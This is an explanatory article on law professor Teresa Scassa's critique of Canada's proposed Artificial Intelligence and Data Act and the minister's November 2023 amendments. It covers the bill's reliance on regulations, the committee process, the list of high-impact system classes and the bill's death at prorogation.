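# Teresa Scassa's response to Minister Champagne's November 2023 amendments to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

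## What was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and what had Scassa said about it before the amendments?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on the development and use of artificial intelligence in the private sector. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, introduced it on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. On 28 November 2023 he sent the text of extensive amendments to AIDA, with his reasons for them, to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), which was studying the bill. The bill never became law. It was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022).

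Teresa Scassa holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy at the University of Ottawa. Months before the amendments, her *Canadian Bar Review* article *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023) recommended that Canada scrap AIDA and start again with a proper consultation. The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* reports that digital rights advocates and other academics also pressed for more public consultation while the committee studied the bill.

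By then, Scassa had co-edited a book on AI and Canadian law and co-written an article on algorithmic bias in health care. Kardash's *The Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* lists her as a panellist at a December 2022 roundtable about the bill. She was also a member of the federal government's advisory council on AI, but this did not give her a role in AIDA because, as she notes in her article, the council's mandate did not include advice on regulating AI.

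### The bill as tabled

Bill C-27 combined three acts. Two of them, a private-sector privacy law and an act creating a tribunal to go with it, came from an earlier bill that died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021, according to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022). The third, AIDA, was new and came as a surprise. Scassa noted that the government had held no public consultation on it, and that the minister's mandate letter of December 2021 mentioned AI only in connection with standards, innovation and research. In its comments on the bill, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2022) cited her on the lack of notice.

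In the original text of AIDA, which AGORA's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) reproduces, the main rules covered anyone who designed, developed, made available or managed an AI system in the course of international or interprovincial trade. The federal government has constitutional power over such trade, while business within a single province is mostly a provincial matter. Scassa reduced the test to whether an organisation operates for profit and whether it has Canadian customers outside the province or country of its headquarters. The customer criterion follows from the bill's wording, but the profit criterion is her inference, because the bill did not mention profit.

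The act did not apply to federal government institutions. It also excluded any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies, and cabinet could extend this exclusion to other departments and agencies. Scassa objected that the defence exclusion would cover even software for recruitment or staff management. The text supports her reading, since it did not limit the exclusion to military purposes. The European Union's proposed AI Act, by contrast, exempted only systems for exclusively military use. Canada's defence department had already made headlines in 2020 by contracting for an AI tool to help with hiring.

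Most of the duties attached to "high-impact systems", a category that the bill named without describing. The duties themselves took up seven short sections:

- Anyone who handled anonymized data for an AI system had to establish measures for anonymizing and managing it (section 6).
- Anyone responsible for an AI system had to assess whether it was high-impact (section 7).
- If it was, they had to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output (section 8), and monitor whether the mitigation worked (section 9).
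- They had to keep records of all this (section 10).
- Whoever made a high-impact system available, or ran one, had to publish a plain-language description of it (section 11).
- They had to notify the minister if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm (section 12).

AIDA defined "harm" narrowly as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or an individual's economic loss. "Biased output" meant content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that disadvantaged an individual, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. Output designed to reduce a group's existing disadvantages did not count as biased.

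Scassa argued that these definitions missed collective harm. A racially biased hiring system deprives individuals of jobs, but it also prolongs poverty and alienation across a community, and some biases only become visible in the aggregate. Ottawa's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already required federal departments to consider effects on communities as well as on individuals. The wording supports her, since every branch of the harm definition ends in "an individual". The side-by-side text in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows that the November amendments left that definition unchanged.

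Two of her related claims are weaker. She described the harms in the bill as quantifiable, which fits property damage and economic loss but does not easily fit psychological harm. She also wrote that the bill defined high-risk systems by their impact on individuals, but the bill did not define them. Cabinet could have written criteria that took whole communities into account, although the duty to mitigate would still have concerned harm to individuals and biased output.

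AIDA made the minister of industry responsible for enforcement unless cabinet chose another minister. The minister could demand records, order an audit at the company's expense, require changes after the audit, and order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could also designate a senior official of the minister's own department as AI and Data Commissioner. People who believed a system had harmed them had no right under AIDA to complain or sue.

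Scassa called this oversight reactive because the minister needed reasonable grounds to suspect a contravention before acting. That requirement applied to audits, but section 13 let the minister demand the basic records under section 10 without any grounds.

There were two routes to punishment. The lighter one was an administrative monetary penalty, a fine without a prosecution, and the bill left the amounts, the procedure and the appeals to later rules. The other was prosecution, and here the bill was specific (amounts in Canadian dollars):

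| Offence | Maximum fine for an organisation | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Breaching sections 6 to 12, or obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor | The greater of $10 million and 3% of global revenue; on summary conviction, $5 million and 2% | A fine at the court's discretion; on summary conviction, $50,000 |
| Using personal information known to come from a crime, or knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that then causes serious harm, or releasing one to defraud the public | The greater of $25 million and 5% of global revenue; on summary conviction, $20 million and 4% | A fine at the court's discretion and prison for up to five years less a day; on summary conviction, $100,000 and up to two years less a day |

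In a footnote to her article, Scassa ties AIDA's offences to trade across borders. This is true of the offences in the first row, but those in the second row applied to "every person", without mentioning trade or requiring the system to be high-impact.

### What the bill left to regulations

All seven duty sections referred to regulations, which are binding rules that the cabinet or a minister makes under an act without a new vote in Parliament. In the abstract of her 25 May 2023 article, Scassa called the bill "challenging to fully understand" for this reason. She then went through each power the bill gave. Cabinet would set the criteria for high-impact systems, the method for assessing them, the measures for reducing risk, the threshold for "material harm" and nearly the whole scheme of administrative penalties. The minister would decide what records companies had to keep and what they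 had to publish.

The act's central definition was circular. The act defined a high-impact system as an AI system that met the criteria for a high-impact system in the regulations, and there were no regulations. Scassa noticed this, as did Elizabeth May, a Green member of Parliament. May complained of tautology in the House on 7 March 2023 and, according to openparliament.ca, asked when anyone would know what the bill meant.

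Section 8 illustrates the difficulty. It required a person responsible for a high-impact system to "establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output", in accordance with the regulations. Suppose a Toronto company sells employers in Calgary software that ranks résumés. Its lawyers could learn from the bill that the company was responsible for the software because it sold the product across a provincial border. They could also learn, in outline, which risks mattered, and that the fine for neglecting section 8 could reach $10 million or more.

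They could not tell whether section 8 applied to the software. If it did, they could not tell what it required, for example whether one bias test before launch was enough or each employer needed a new one. The definition of "biased output" was also incomplete, because cabinet could decide what counted as a justification for treating people differently.

The government had published a companion document to the bill that listed factors for judging impact, including the severity of possible harms, the scale of use and whether people could realistically opt out. Scassa presented these factors alongside the statutory definition in a talk to law librarians on 29 May 2023, also titled *Regulating AI in Canada*. The factors would have helped the Toronto company guess, but they were not binding, and cabinet could have chosen others. In the same talk, she estimated that the necessary regulations would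 take at least two years after the bill passed, so they would arrive in late 2025 at the earliest, followed by a period of gentle enforcement.

The preamble to Bill C-27 called for an "agile regulatory framework", but Scassa thought the government had misunderstood the word "agile". In the World Economic Forum report she drew on, an agile regulator runs supervised trials with companies (regulatory sandboxes), measures the results and adjusts. That requires a regulator, and AIDA did not create a separate one. Regulations are easier to change than statutes, and the usual defence of leaving rules to them is that technology moves faster than Parliament. Moving rules from an act into regulations also changes who writes them, but it does not by itself help the writers learn from experience.

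She also warned that key parts of the act might never take effect. She cited Canada's 2010 anti-spam law, which included a right for individuals to sue that was still not in force when she wrote. The bill supports her warning more strongly than she claimed. She wrote that cabinet "must" make several of the regulations, but section 36 provided only that cabinet "may" make them and set no deadline. Without a regulation setting the criteria, no system could have been high-impact, and sections 8, 9, 11 and 12 would not have applied to any system.

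Scassa's best-known description of the bill is "almost a regulatory blank cheque". The "almost" is warranted because Parliament would have fixed the meaning of harm, the minister's powers, the maximum fines and a handful of serious offences that needed no regulations. But the description is fair on the two things a company or a citizen would most want to know: which systems the act covered and what their makers had to do.

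In the article, Scassa contrasted AIDA with Canada's existing private-sector privacy law, which had adopted a code that industry, consumer groups and others negotiated beforehand. She wanted Ottawa to build similar agreement with the provinces and the public. Meanwhile, it could give more money and authority to existing regulators, such as the privacy, competition and human rights commissioners, and those in health, transport and finance. She also suggested an independent agency for the kind of scheme set out in AIDA. She said explicitly that opposing this bill did not mean opposing AI regulation.

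### The November letter and the new definition of AI

In his letter of 28 November 2023, Champagne came close to conceding the complaint about vagueness. In the package from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), he told the committee that the most consistent feedback from stakeholders and parliamentarians since June 2022 had been a request for more clarity. The amendments covered five areas: high-impact systems, alignment with international rules, the duties of each party along the AI value chain (from the developer of a model to the operator of a finished system), general-purpose systems, and the role of the AI and Data Commissioner.

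One change was to the definition of an AI system, which affected the reach of the rest of the act. The original bill had defined an AI system as technology that, with at least partial autonomy, "processes data related to human activities" using a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning "or another technique". Although the last phrase kept the list of methods from excluding much, the reference to human activities could exclude a good deal. For example, a program that predicts equipment failures from vibration readings might well have fallen outside the act, however dangerous its mistakes.

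The new wording dropped the methods, the reference to human activities and the mention of autonomy. Any technological system would count as AI if it drew inferences from a model to produce output, such as a prediction or a decision. ISED explained that inference would separate AI from ordinary computing. It also said the change brought AIDA closer to a new definition that Canada had helped negotiate at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries.

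The EU AI Act's definition is also based on inference, but the version quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* adds that a system operates with some level of autonomy and that its outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The new Canadian definition had neither element, so on its face it was broader. No comment by Scassa on the new definition has come to light. The new definition did remove one limit relevant to her article, in which she had criticised AIDA for confining its data rules to bias and re-identification in data about people.

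## What did Scassa object to in the way the bill was being amended?

Scassa objected to having to comment on the AIDA amendments without seeing their wording, and she doubted that amendments could fix the bill. Nearly all of her recorded objections to the amending process date from October 2023, when only an outline of the amendments was public.

### Hearings on a bill about to change

Champagne opened INDU's hearings on 26 September 2023 by promising amendments to AIDA and to the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, the privacy law in Part 1 of the bill, but he brought no text. Michael Geist, a colleague of Scassa's at the University of Ottawa, later told the committee that the government had originally planned to withhold the wording until clause-by-clause review, when a committee votes on each clause and on motions to amend it (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology,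 *Evidence*, 2023).

Opposition members, who had a majority on the committee (INDU), saw little use in witnesses criticising clauses that were about to change. Their argument over the draft amendments interrupted the privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, just after his opening remarks, according to Tech Newsday's *Search engines, social media platforms to come under Canada's AI law* (2023). On 28 September the committee adopted a motion demanding the drafts.

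The minister replied on 3 October with a 12-page letter. It described the planned changes to AIDA, including the kinds of system that would count as high-impact, but did not contain the amendments themselves. Scassa told the news site IT World Canada by email that the letter was just "an outline of what the government has in mind" and that the committee and witnesses "will have to be satisfied with that", which she called "frustrating".

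This is her most direct complaint about the procedure, but it is mild. She did not accuse the government of bad faith or ask the committee to stop its hearings.

Officials from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) appeared before the INDU committee on 17 October. According to Champagne's account in the ISED package, the committee then asked for the full text of the privacy amendments but agreed to wait for the AIDA amendments until it began hearings on that act. If so, the committee shared responsibility from then on for the absence of the AIDA text.

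In an October hearing transcribed by openParliament, Conservative MP Rick Perkins reminded colleagues that the minister had promised amendments that would let them "move forward very quickly", and complained that officials were still unsure of the wording on privacy. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce liked the direction of many of the changes, but told IT World Canada, in *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*, that businesses could not properly assess them without the wording. It wanted Parliament to split the bill so that the privacy part could go ahead while the AI part got more study.

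### What a minister's letter can change

The letters had no legal effect. The House of Commons had sent Bill C-27 to the INDU committee in April 2023 after second reading, the vote that approves a bill in principle. In committee, the text could change only if a member moved an amendment during clause-by-clause review and the committee voted for it. Other members could propose changes to each amendment before the vote. Ministers do not normally sit on committees, so a Liberal member would have had to move Champagne's amendments. The full House and then the Senate would still have had to vote on the bill.

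Geist said on 26 October that the members had the bill and "essentially a memo from the minister". The package of 28 November was more useful because it contained numbered motions that were ready to be moved, though nobody had moved them yet.

A committee's amendments must also stay within the scope and principle of the bill that the House approved at second reading, and the chair can rule out any that go further. Members could tighten AIDA's definitions or add to the duties it imposes, but not replace it with a different kind of law. An amendment that requires new public spending needs a royal recommendation, which only a minister can obtain.

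Under these rules, opposition members could hardly have used a motion to create the independent agency that Scassa had suggested in her 2023 article. Nor could any amendment have brought about the negotiations with the provinces and the public that she thought should come before the drafting.

### Her testimony and her remarks to The Logic

Scassa appeared before INDU on 26 October with Geist and three other witnesses. Each had five minutes for opening remarks on all three acts. She spent hers on the privacy act and told members she would gladly take questions about her "very substantial concerns" with AIDA. Members asked her about privacy instead: the proposed tribunal, the sharing of data for social purposes, and information that companies collect from public websites.

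Scassa commented on the merits of AIDA only once that day, at the end of an answer about the privacy act. Perkins had asked how to restore the balance between individuals and businesses in that act. Scassa said she was sorry that the committee could not give the privacy act its full attention and had to divide its time with AIDA, "which is very seriously problematic as well". She gave no opinion in the hearing on the October outline.

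In the same answer, Scassa said Ottawa had rewritten its old privacy statute instead of making targeted changes, carrying over some provisions word for word while redefining terms they depended on. In her opening remarks, she had given the example of section 39, which allowed organisations to disclose "de-identified" data for socially beneficial purposes without people's knowledge or consent. The government had copied the section from an earlier bill, in which "de-identified" meant what Bill C-27 called "anonymized", the more protected category. Bill C-27 gave the term a weaker meaning without changing the section, so people lost some protection.

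Scassa expected more problems of this sort to surface after the bill passed, and she worried because Parliament takes so long to return to a law. She was talking about privacy, but her reasoning also applies to AIDA. A witness can learn from an outline that a definition will change, but not how the new definition will affect a duty several pages later. Champagne made much the same point in November, when he called his AIDA amendments "substantial and interlinked" and asked members to review them as a whole. This was sensible advice, but witnesses could not have followed it in October.

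Others were harsher than Scassa that day. Geist said that promising amendments without their text "broke the hearings", because witnesses were left commenting on an old bill. He suggested shelving the AI part for now or studying it separately. Brenda McPhail of McMaster University told the committee that many critics wanted to reset AIDA rather than revise it. Scassa had already called for a reset in her article, but she did not repeat the demand in her testimony.

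Scassa was blunter with The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. In *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work—or a do-over*, published on 30 October, Hemmadi (2023) quoted her on the planned changes and the regulations that would follow: "That still leaves the overall structure and approach baked into the legislation". Champagne had said Canada could be the first country with a regulatory framework for AI. Scassa replied that there was "no prize" for being first and proposed a "broad national conversation on how to approach AI governance".

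Scassa's objection to the process was tied to her objection to the bill. She thought the government had chosen the wrong design without asking anyone, so even prompt and complete amendments would have come too late. If AIDA's only problem had been a few vague terms, late amendments would have been an inconvenience, and the committee could have fixed the terms once it had the text. The rules on scope support her about the design, at least for the larger alternatives she had in mind, though they do not prove that the design was bad.

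Other critics, from some civil society groups, told Hemmadi that they were concentrating on improving AIDA because many members of Parliament seemed willing to keep the bill moving. A group with limited time could reasonably prefer a better version of a flawed act to a consultation that no government had promised. Scassa did not address that argument in her reported remarks.

### After the text arrived

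Scassa's October 2023 statements responded to an outline of the amendments, and no written comment by her on the actual text from the weeks after 28 November has come to light. She discussed the text in a December webinar run by the law firm Osler, with two of its partners, Michael Fekete and Sam Ip. Osler's *Key Features And Implications Of ISED's Sweeping Amendments* (2024) lists the topics, including the breadth of the high-impact category and the plans for enforcement. The panel ended with recommendations for INDU, but the written summary attributes no view to her.

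On 14 December, more than 25 organisations, experts and academics sent INDU an open letter asking for AIDA to be separated from the privacy parts of the bill, put to a full public consultation and redrafted, according to OpenMedia's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation* (2023). OpenMedia pointed out that the minister had published his 38-page package midway through the hearings. The letter's demands resemble Scassa's, but it is unconfirmed whether she signed it.

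Six days later, in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) acknowledged that the government might be able to explain some of the flaws he saw in the new text. He doubted that INDU had enough time left to study and debate them properly, and he was not sure that a committee was the right place to start. The "2.0" in his title suggests that he thought the bill had changed a lot.

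### The government's case for speed

The government disputed the charge that it had not consulted. According to Hemmadi, Champagne told INDU in September that officials had discussed Bill C-27 at over 300 meetings since tabling it, with people from business, universities and civil society groups. A month later, the Liberal member Ryan Turnbull told Scassa's panel that the AIDA portion "went through over 300 consultations".

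Turnbull claimed more than Champagne did. Champagne's figure covered the whole bill, including its privacy provisions, and counted only meetings held after the government tabled it. Scassa's complaint was about the period before tabling. By June 2022 the government had already chosen the structure she wanted the public to discuss, so later meetings could only help adjust it.

Still, the meetings seem to have had an effect. In *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations* (2024), AI Governance and Safety Canada, an advocacy group with every reason to be demanding, called the amendments "commendable" and a significant improvement. It thought the government had taken feedback seriously, though it listed five further changes that the bill needed. This is good evidence that the minister did not treat the meetings as a formality. But it does not answer Scassa's point about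 structure, because a government can listen carefully to comments on a plan it has no intention of replacing.

Champagne also argued against delay. In his November letter he warned that without AIDA, AI systems would "remain unregulated in Canada for many more years". He said that once the technology had spread through society, it would be hard to change people's expectations or put past harms right. He added that uncertainty about the rules would drive investors away. In April 2023, 75 AI experts had also urged Parliament to pass AIDA quickly despite its possible flaws, according to Tech Newsday's *Experts urge changes to proposed Canadian privacy, AI laws before today's hearing*.

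The word "unregulated" was an exaggeration. In the annex explaining the amendments, the minister's department acknowledged that privacy and human rights law already covered the listed uses of AI to some degree. The department left medical devices off the list because Health Canada already regulated them strictly.

The investment argument was also weak. Executives had told The Logic that leaving so much to future regulations created its own uncertainty, and passing the act would not have removed it. More hearings would have added a few months to the wait, but most of the wait came from the bill's reliance on regulations, which Scassa expected to take two years or more.

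Champagne's stronger argument was political, and it turned out to be right. A bill that doesn't pass when it has the chance may not get another, and a "national conversation" has no deadline.

### How the bill died

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) was still working on the bill in the autumn of 2024. Its *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) record that it resumed consideration on 26 September. In one clause-by-clause meeting that openParliament transcribes, members were debating a change to the ninth Conservative amendment and had only reached clause 2, which contained the privacy act, while AIDA was in clause 39.

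The minutes of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2024) record that members then debated a motion to spend two weeks on credit card practices and return to Bill C-27 on 21 October. On 21 November the committee confirmed that its study of the bill would stay paused until at least February 2025. Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024) reports that the committee still had a long list of amendments to consider and that the parties disagreed about both the privacy tribunal and AIDA.

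On 6 January 2025, at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request, the Governor General prorogued Parliament, ending the session before the committee had reached the AIDA amendments. Blakes' *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explains that prorogation ends every bill still before Parliament.

Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, blame a series of missed opportunities that delayed the act until it died. The committee's records point to a more immediate cause. In October 2023 Scassa had regretted the time that AIDA took from privacy, but a year later a dispute over the privacy act was keeping the committee from reaching AIDA. Splitting the bill, as the Chamber of Commerce and the December signatories had asked, would have removed that obstacle but would not have guaranteed a majority for AIDA, on which the parties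 were also divided.

### Canadian AI law since, and Scassa's view of the lessons

The next government did not revive the bill. Evan Solomon, the new AI minister, told The Logic (2025) in June 2025 that he would not reintroduce AIDA wholesale but was considering which parts to keep. He also promised to consult before introducing any new rules, as Scassa had wanted in 2022. The 2026 federal strategy, *AI for All*, mentions a Safe Social Media Act but does not commit to any new AI law, according to National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy*. INDU held the last meeting of a new study of AI in industry on 16 June 2026, and Giuliani (2026) expected its report in the fall.

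Scassa was a witness in that study. On 9 March 2026, at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, the Conservative member Ted Falk asked her where the government's preparation of Bill C-27 had fallen short. She repeated her complaint about the lack of public consultation, though she said there might have been discussions behind the scenes. Consultation would have given the government a chance to explain its unusual approach, which it explained only nine months later, in the companion document. In the meantime, she said, misconceptions developed about the bill and made it very difficult to move forward.

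This reverses Champagne's argument, because it implies that consultation helps a law pass and haste makes it more likely to fail. The explanation is plausible and fits the calls for a reset in late 2023. But distrust of AIDA does not explain why members spent so long on clause 2.

She also reminded the committee that generative AI had reached the public in November 2022, five months after the government tabled a bill that "was not prepared" for it. A year of consultation beforehand might have caught the change, or it might have produced an agreed text that the next change made obsolete. Scassa admitted that the speed of AI makes it very difficult for regulators to keep up.

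By then she was no longer asking for a replacement for AIDA. She told members that Canada already had a considerable amount of AI regulation, spread across privacy law, human rights commissions, financial regulators, technical standards and government directives. Much of it was voluntary, and in a KPMG survey she cited, 92% of Canadians believed the country had no AI regulation. She proposed a national body to coordinate these rules and give people somewhere to take their concerns. When a Liberal member asked whether regulation deters investment, she said that clear rules can help innovators know how to act, but added that "there are some innovations we really need to get in the way of" (openParliament, *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*).

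Scassa was unimpressed by the 2026 strategy. Solomon had said he wanted AI regulation to be "light, tight and right". She told National Magazine that the government had achieved "light" but did not seem to have much of a plan for the rest.

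## Did the list of high-impact systems meet her criticism?

The list met about half of Scassa's criticism. She had objected that nobody could learn from AIDA which systems it covered or what their makers had to do. Under the amendments, most companies could have read the act to find out whether it covered their systems, but they would still have had to wait for regulations to learn much of what it required of them.

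### The schedule and its seven classes

Austin and colleagues compare the original, circular definition of a high-impact system with the new wording, which covered any AI system with at least one intended use that "may reasonably be concluded" to fall within a class listed in a schedule to the act.

One listed use was enough, so a company could not avoid the definition by adding harmless purposes. The word "reasonably" made the test objective, so a firm that marketed a "text-sorting tool" to recruiters could not have relied on a disclaimer in the manual. But the definition did not settle whose intention counted if an employer put an ordinary chatbot to a listed use, such as ranking job applicants, against its maker's wishes.

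The schedule had seven classes, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) explained in Annex B of the November letter:

1. **Employment.** This class covered determinations about recruitment, referral, hiring, pay, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer and termination. ISED's worry was that systems trained on past decisions repeat past discrimination, even in choosing who sees a job advertisement.
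2. **Services.** This covered whether an individual gets a service, its type and cost, and who gets it first. ISED's example was redlining, the practice of withholding services from people in certain neighbourhoods.
3. **Biometrics.** This covered the use of biometric information to identify people or to assess their behaviour or state of mind. It left out checks of identity that a person consents to, such as unlocking a phone with a face.
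4. **Online content.** This covered moderating or ranking what people see on an online communications platform, including search engines and social media. ISED noted that automated moderators can treat people who describe violence they suffered like those who commit it.
5. **Health care and emergency services.** ISED had in mind software that sorts patients in an emergency ward or gives health advice online. The class excluded medical devices for humans.
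6. **Courts and administrative bodies.** This covered systems used in making a determination about an individual who is a party to proceedings, such as a prediction of whether an offender will commit another crime.
7. **Policing.** This covered any system that helps a peace officer carry out law enforcement duties.

The last two classes look odd in an act that did not regulate governments' own use of AI. ISED answered that private firms build and run many of the systems that courts, hospitals and police use, and AIDA would have applied to systems that firms sold to them across provincial or national borders. A city police force that wrote its own software would have been outside both the act and the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. ISED cited the directive as a safeguard, but it covers only federal institutions. The force would still have had to respect the Canadian Charter of Rights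 and Freedoms.

### Changing the list

Section 36.1 let cabinet add, vary or delete a class by regulation, without a vote in Parliament. Cabinet first had to consider the risk of adverse impacts on individuals, the economy and society, how severe and extensive they were, and the social and economic circumstances of the people affected. It also had to consider whether another federal or provincial act already regulated the use adequately.

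The reference to society came closer to addressing Scassa's concern about collective harm than anything in the original bill. But it would have guided only cabinet's choice of classes of high-impact systems, not what companies had to do.

Sookman called the factors a significant improvement but pointed out that cabinet only had to consider them. It could have added a use that another law already regulated well, as long as it had considered the overlap. He also wanted cabinet to weigh the effects of regulation on trade and innovation.

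The text supports him on the first point. ISED overstated the similarity when it compared section 36.1, the provision on overlap, to section 93(4) of the Canadian Environmental Protection Act. Section 93(4) forbids cabinet from regulating an aspect of a toxic substance when cabinet considers that another federal act already gives sufficient protection, and section 36.1 contained no such bar.

Section 37.1 allowed regulations to "distinguish among different categories of artificial intelligence systems". ISED said this would permit separate rules for classes and subclasses of high-impact systems, a natural reading, although the section didn't use either term. For instance, regulations could have set stricter rules for hospital triage software than for software that sends appointment reminders. AI Governance and Safety Canada called the combination of an updatable schedule and separate rules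 "a very elegant solution", better than the fixed categories the organization had first proposed.

### Scassa on the classes

The only known comment by Scassa on a particular class is second-hand. Sookman quotes a post on Scassa's blog in which she called the category for courts and administrative bodies "confusing because it identifies the context rather than the tools as high impact". She suggested that it should perhaps cover systems "used to determine the rights, entitlements or status of individuals". Sookman gives no date for the post, so she may have been responding to the October outline.

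Scassa's criticism applies only partly to the November text. Class 6 covered only systems used "in making a determination" about a party to proceedings, so it excluded a court's payroll software. If she wrote in October, she may not have seen that wording.

Class 6 still depended on who was using the tool. Suppose a tribunal hearing appeals and a private contractor processing first applications use the same software to judge whether people qualify for disability benefits. Class 6 clearly covered the tribunal's use, but the contractor's applicants might not have counted as parties to any proceedings. Class 2 might have covered them, if a benefit is a "service". Scassa's wording would have covered both uses directly.

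Scassa made her remark to The Logic about a structure "baked into the legislation" after the minister had outlined the classes, so the prospect of a list had not satisfied her. It is unknown whether the finished list did, because Osler's summary of the December webinar does not include her opinion of the classes' scope.

### A résumé ranker and a price setter

The Toronto company in the earlier example sells résumé-ranking software to employers in Calgary. A second example is a Montreal company that sells home internet providers in several provinces software that sets each customer's monthly price.

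The amendments let both companies tell whether their systems were high-impact, which they could not do under the original bill. Class 1 named recruitment and hiring, and it covered "matters relating to" determinations, so the ranking software counted even if a recruiter made the final choice. Class 2 named the cost of services to an individual, so it covered the pricing software. If the Montreal company's clients had been shoe shops, its software would probably have been outside the class, because shoes are goods. ISED did not explain why personalised prices needed regulating for broadband but not for shoes.

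Both companies could also have learned more about their duties. Before the first sale, section 10 required them to:

- assess the adverse impacts of intended and reasonably foreseeable uses
- set up measures against harm and biased output, and test whether they worked
- include features for human oversight
- make sure the system performed reliably, even in unusual conditions
- write an operating manual and keep records.

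Section 11 then put duties on whoever managed the system's operations, which might be the employer or the internet provider. They had to keep people overseeing the system, collect user feedback, publish a plain-language description and test the safeguards again. If they found that the system had caused serious harm, they had to stop using it until better safeguards were in place.

The amendments partly settled whether one bias test before launch was enough for the résumé software. The Toronto company would have had to test its safeguards before release, and whoever ran the software would have had to test their own. If a later change could make the company's safeguards less effective, the act would have treated the changed software as a new system, and the duties required before a first sale would have applied again.

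The companies still could not tell what would comply, because six of the eight requirements that section 10 set before a first sale referred directly to regulations. The Toronto company did not know how large a gap between men's and women's scores was allowed, or which oversight features it had to build.

The Montreal company had a harder problem, because a discount for pensioners treats customers differently by age, which is a prohibited ground of discrimination. Whether the discount was biased output depended on what counted as a justification, and under the amendments cabinet kept the power to decide that. The act also set no minimum for "economic loss to an individual", so an extra five dollars a month might have counted as harm.

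Section 14 might have helped a company that was unsure whether its system was high-impact. The AI and Data Commissioner could order the company to hand over its own assessment, and then had to state in writing, with reasons, whether the assessment was right. But the company had no right to request such a ruling.

### Too broad or too narrow

Sookman objected that a system could be "high impact" without posing any risk of harm. The services class alone could cover insurance, banking and almost any online business. He added that requiring a likelihood of harm would not have narrowed the list much, because the bill defined harm so broadly that hurt feelings might qualify.

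The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) made a similar case to INDU on 1 March 2024. It said the list was materially broader than the "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act and would catch many low-risk systems. It wanted the definition to focus on uses with a material or legal effect on matters such as housing, jobs, credit, education and health care.

The Chamber was most persuasive on biometrics. A virtual-reality headset tracks hand movements so the wearer can press buttons on a virtual screen, and some devices read mouth movements to animate an avatar. Either might count as assessing "behaviour", and the amendments did not define biometric information. The Chamber proposed limiting this part of the class to systems that identify emotions. That would have excluded the headset, but also a shop camera that flags customers for moving suspiciously.

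Some of the Chamber's other remedies would have excluded too many systems. It wanted to limit the employment class to decisions that no human reviews, which would exempt most résumé rankers. An applicant ranked 400th out of 500 gets little benefit from a human reviewer who reads only the top 20. It also wanted the services class to cover only government services. This would have excluded redlining by private lenders, which is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's wish to cover credit, housing and insurance.

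The Chamber and Sookman both objected to the class for online content. The Chamber said no other jurisdiction treated content moderation as high-impact AI, and it feared that an office's internal messaging tool might count as a "communications platform". Sookman considered misinformation on such platforms one of the greatest risks to democracy, but he thought Parliament should deal with it in a separate law that weighed freedom of speech. ISED justified the class by the influence of "large" platforms, but the schedule did not mention size, so its wording covered both Facebook and a small commercial forum with an automated spam filter.

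In Annex B, ISED's general reply to complaints about breadth was that duties would scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a class "would require correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". This is a reasonable way to run such a law, and better than leaving out a whole class because some uses within it are harmless.

The act itself did little to adjust its requirements to risk. Section 12 required a company's accountability framework, its written account of who is responsible for what, to reflect the size of the business and the risks of the system, but sections 10 and 11 had no equivalent. Section 37.1 allowed, but did not require, lighter rules for low-risk systems. Sookman and the Chamber both pointed out that Annex B had no legal effect. Even a company with almost nothing to mitigate would have had to carry out the assessment, write the manual and keep the records.

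Other critics worried instead that the bill would miss some systems and only regulate others rather than ban them. Kristen Thomasen, a law professor, told INDU that a single high threshold undermined the flexibility the government wanted, according to openParliament's transcript. One of her examples was an ill-equipped AI system that people with eating disorders had to rely on for help. The bill she was discussing still left "high-impact" undefined. Class 5 would probably have covered the system in her example, since ISED meant the class to include online health advice.

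Other systems did fall outside the list. Sookman noted that the companion document had named autonomous driving as a technology of interest, yet no class covered self-driving cars. The program that predicts equipment failures from vibration readings would have become an AI system under the new definition, but not a high-impact one, even in a chemical plant. Cabinet could have added classes for both, but only after considering whether transport or workplace safety law already dealt with the risks adequately. Those laws may be why the list omitted both.

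Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher, raised a different problem in testimony that openParliament also transcribes. The EU's law classed some systems as unacceptable, including social scoring and face databases built from images scraped off the internet. The Canadian schedule banned nothing and put biometric identification under the same general duties as résumé software. In March 2024, Tessono joined Balsillie, Clement and colleagues in asking for outright bans in *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (2024).

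The two camps could both be right, because the list covered spam filters but left out self-driving cars.

### What remained of the complaint about regulations

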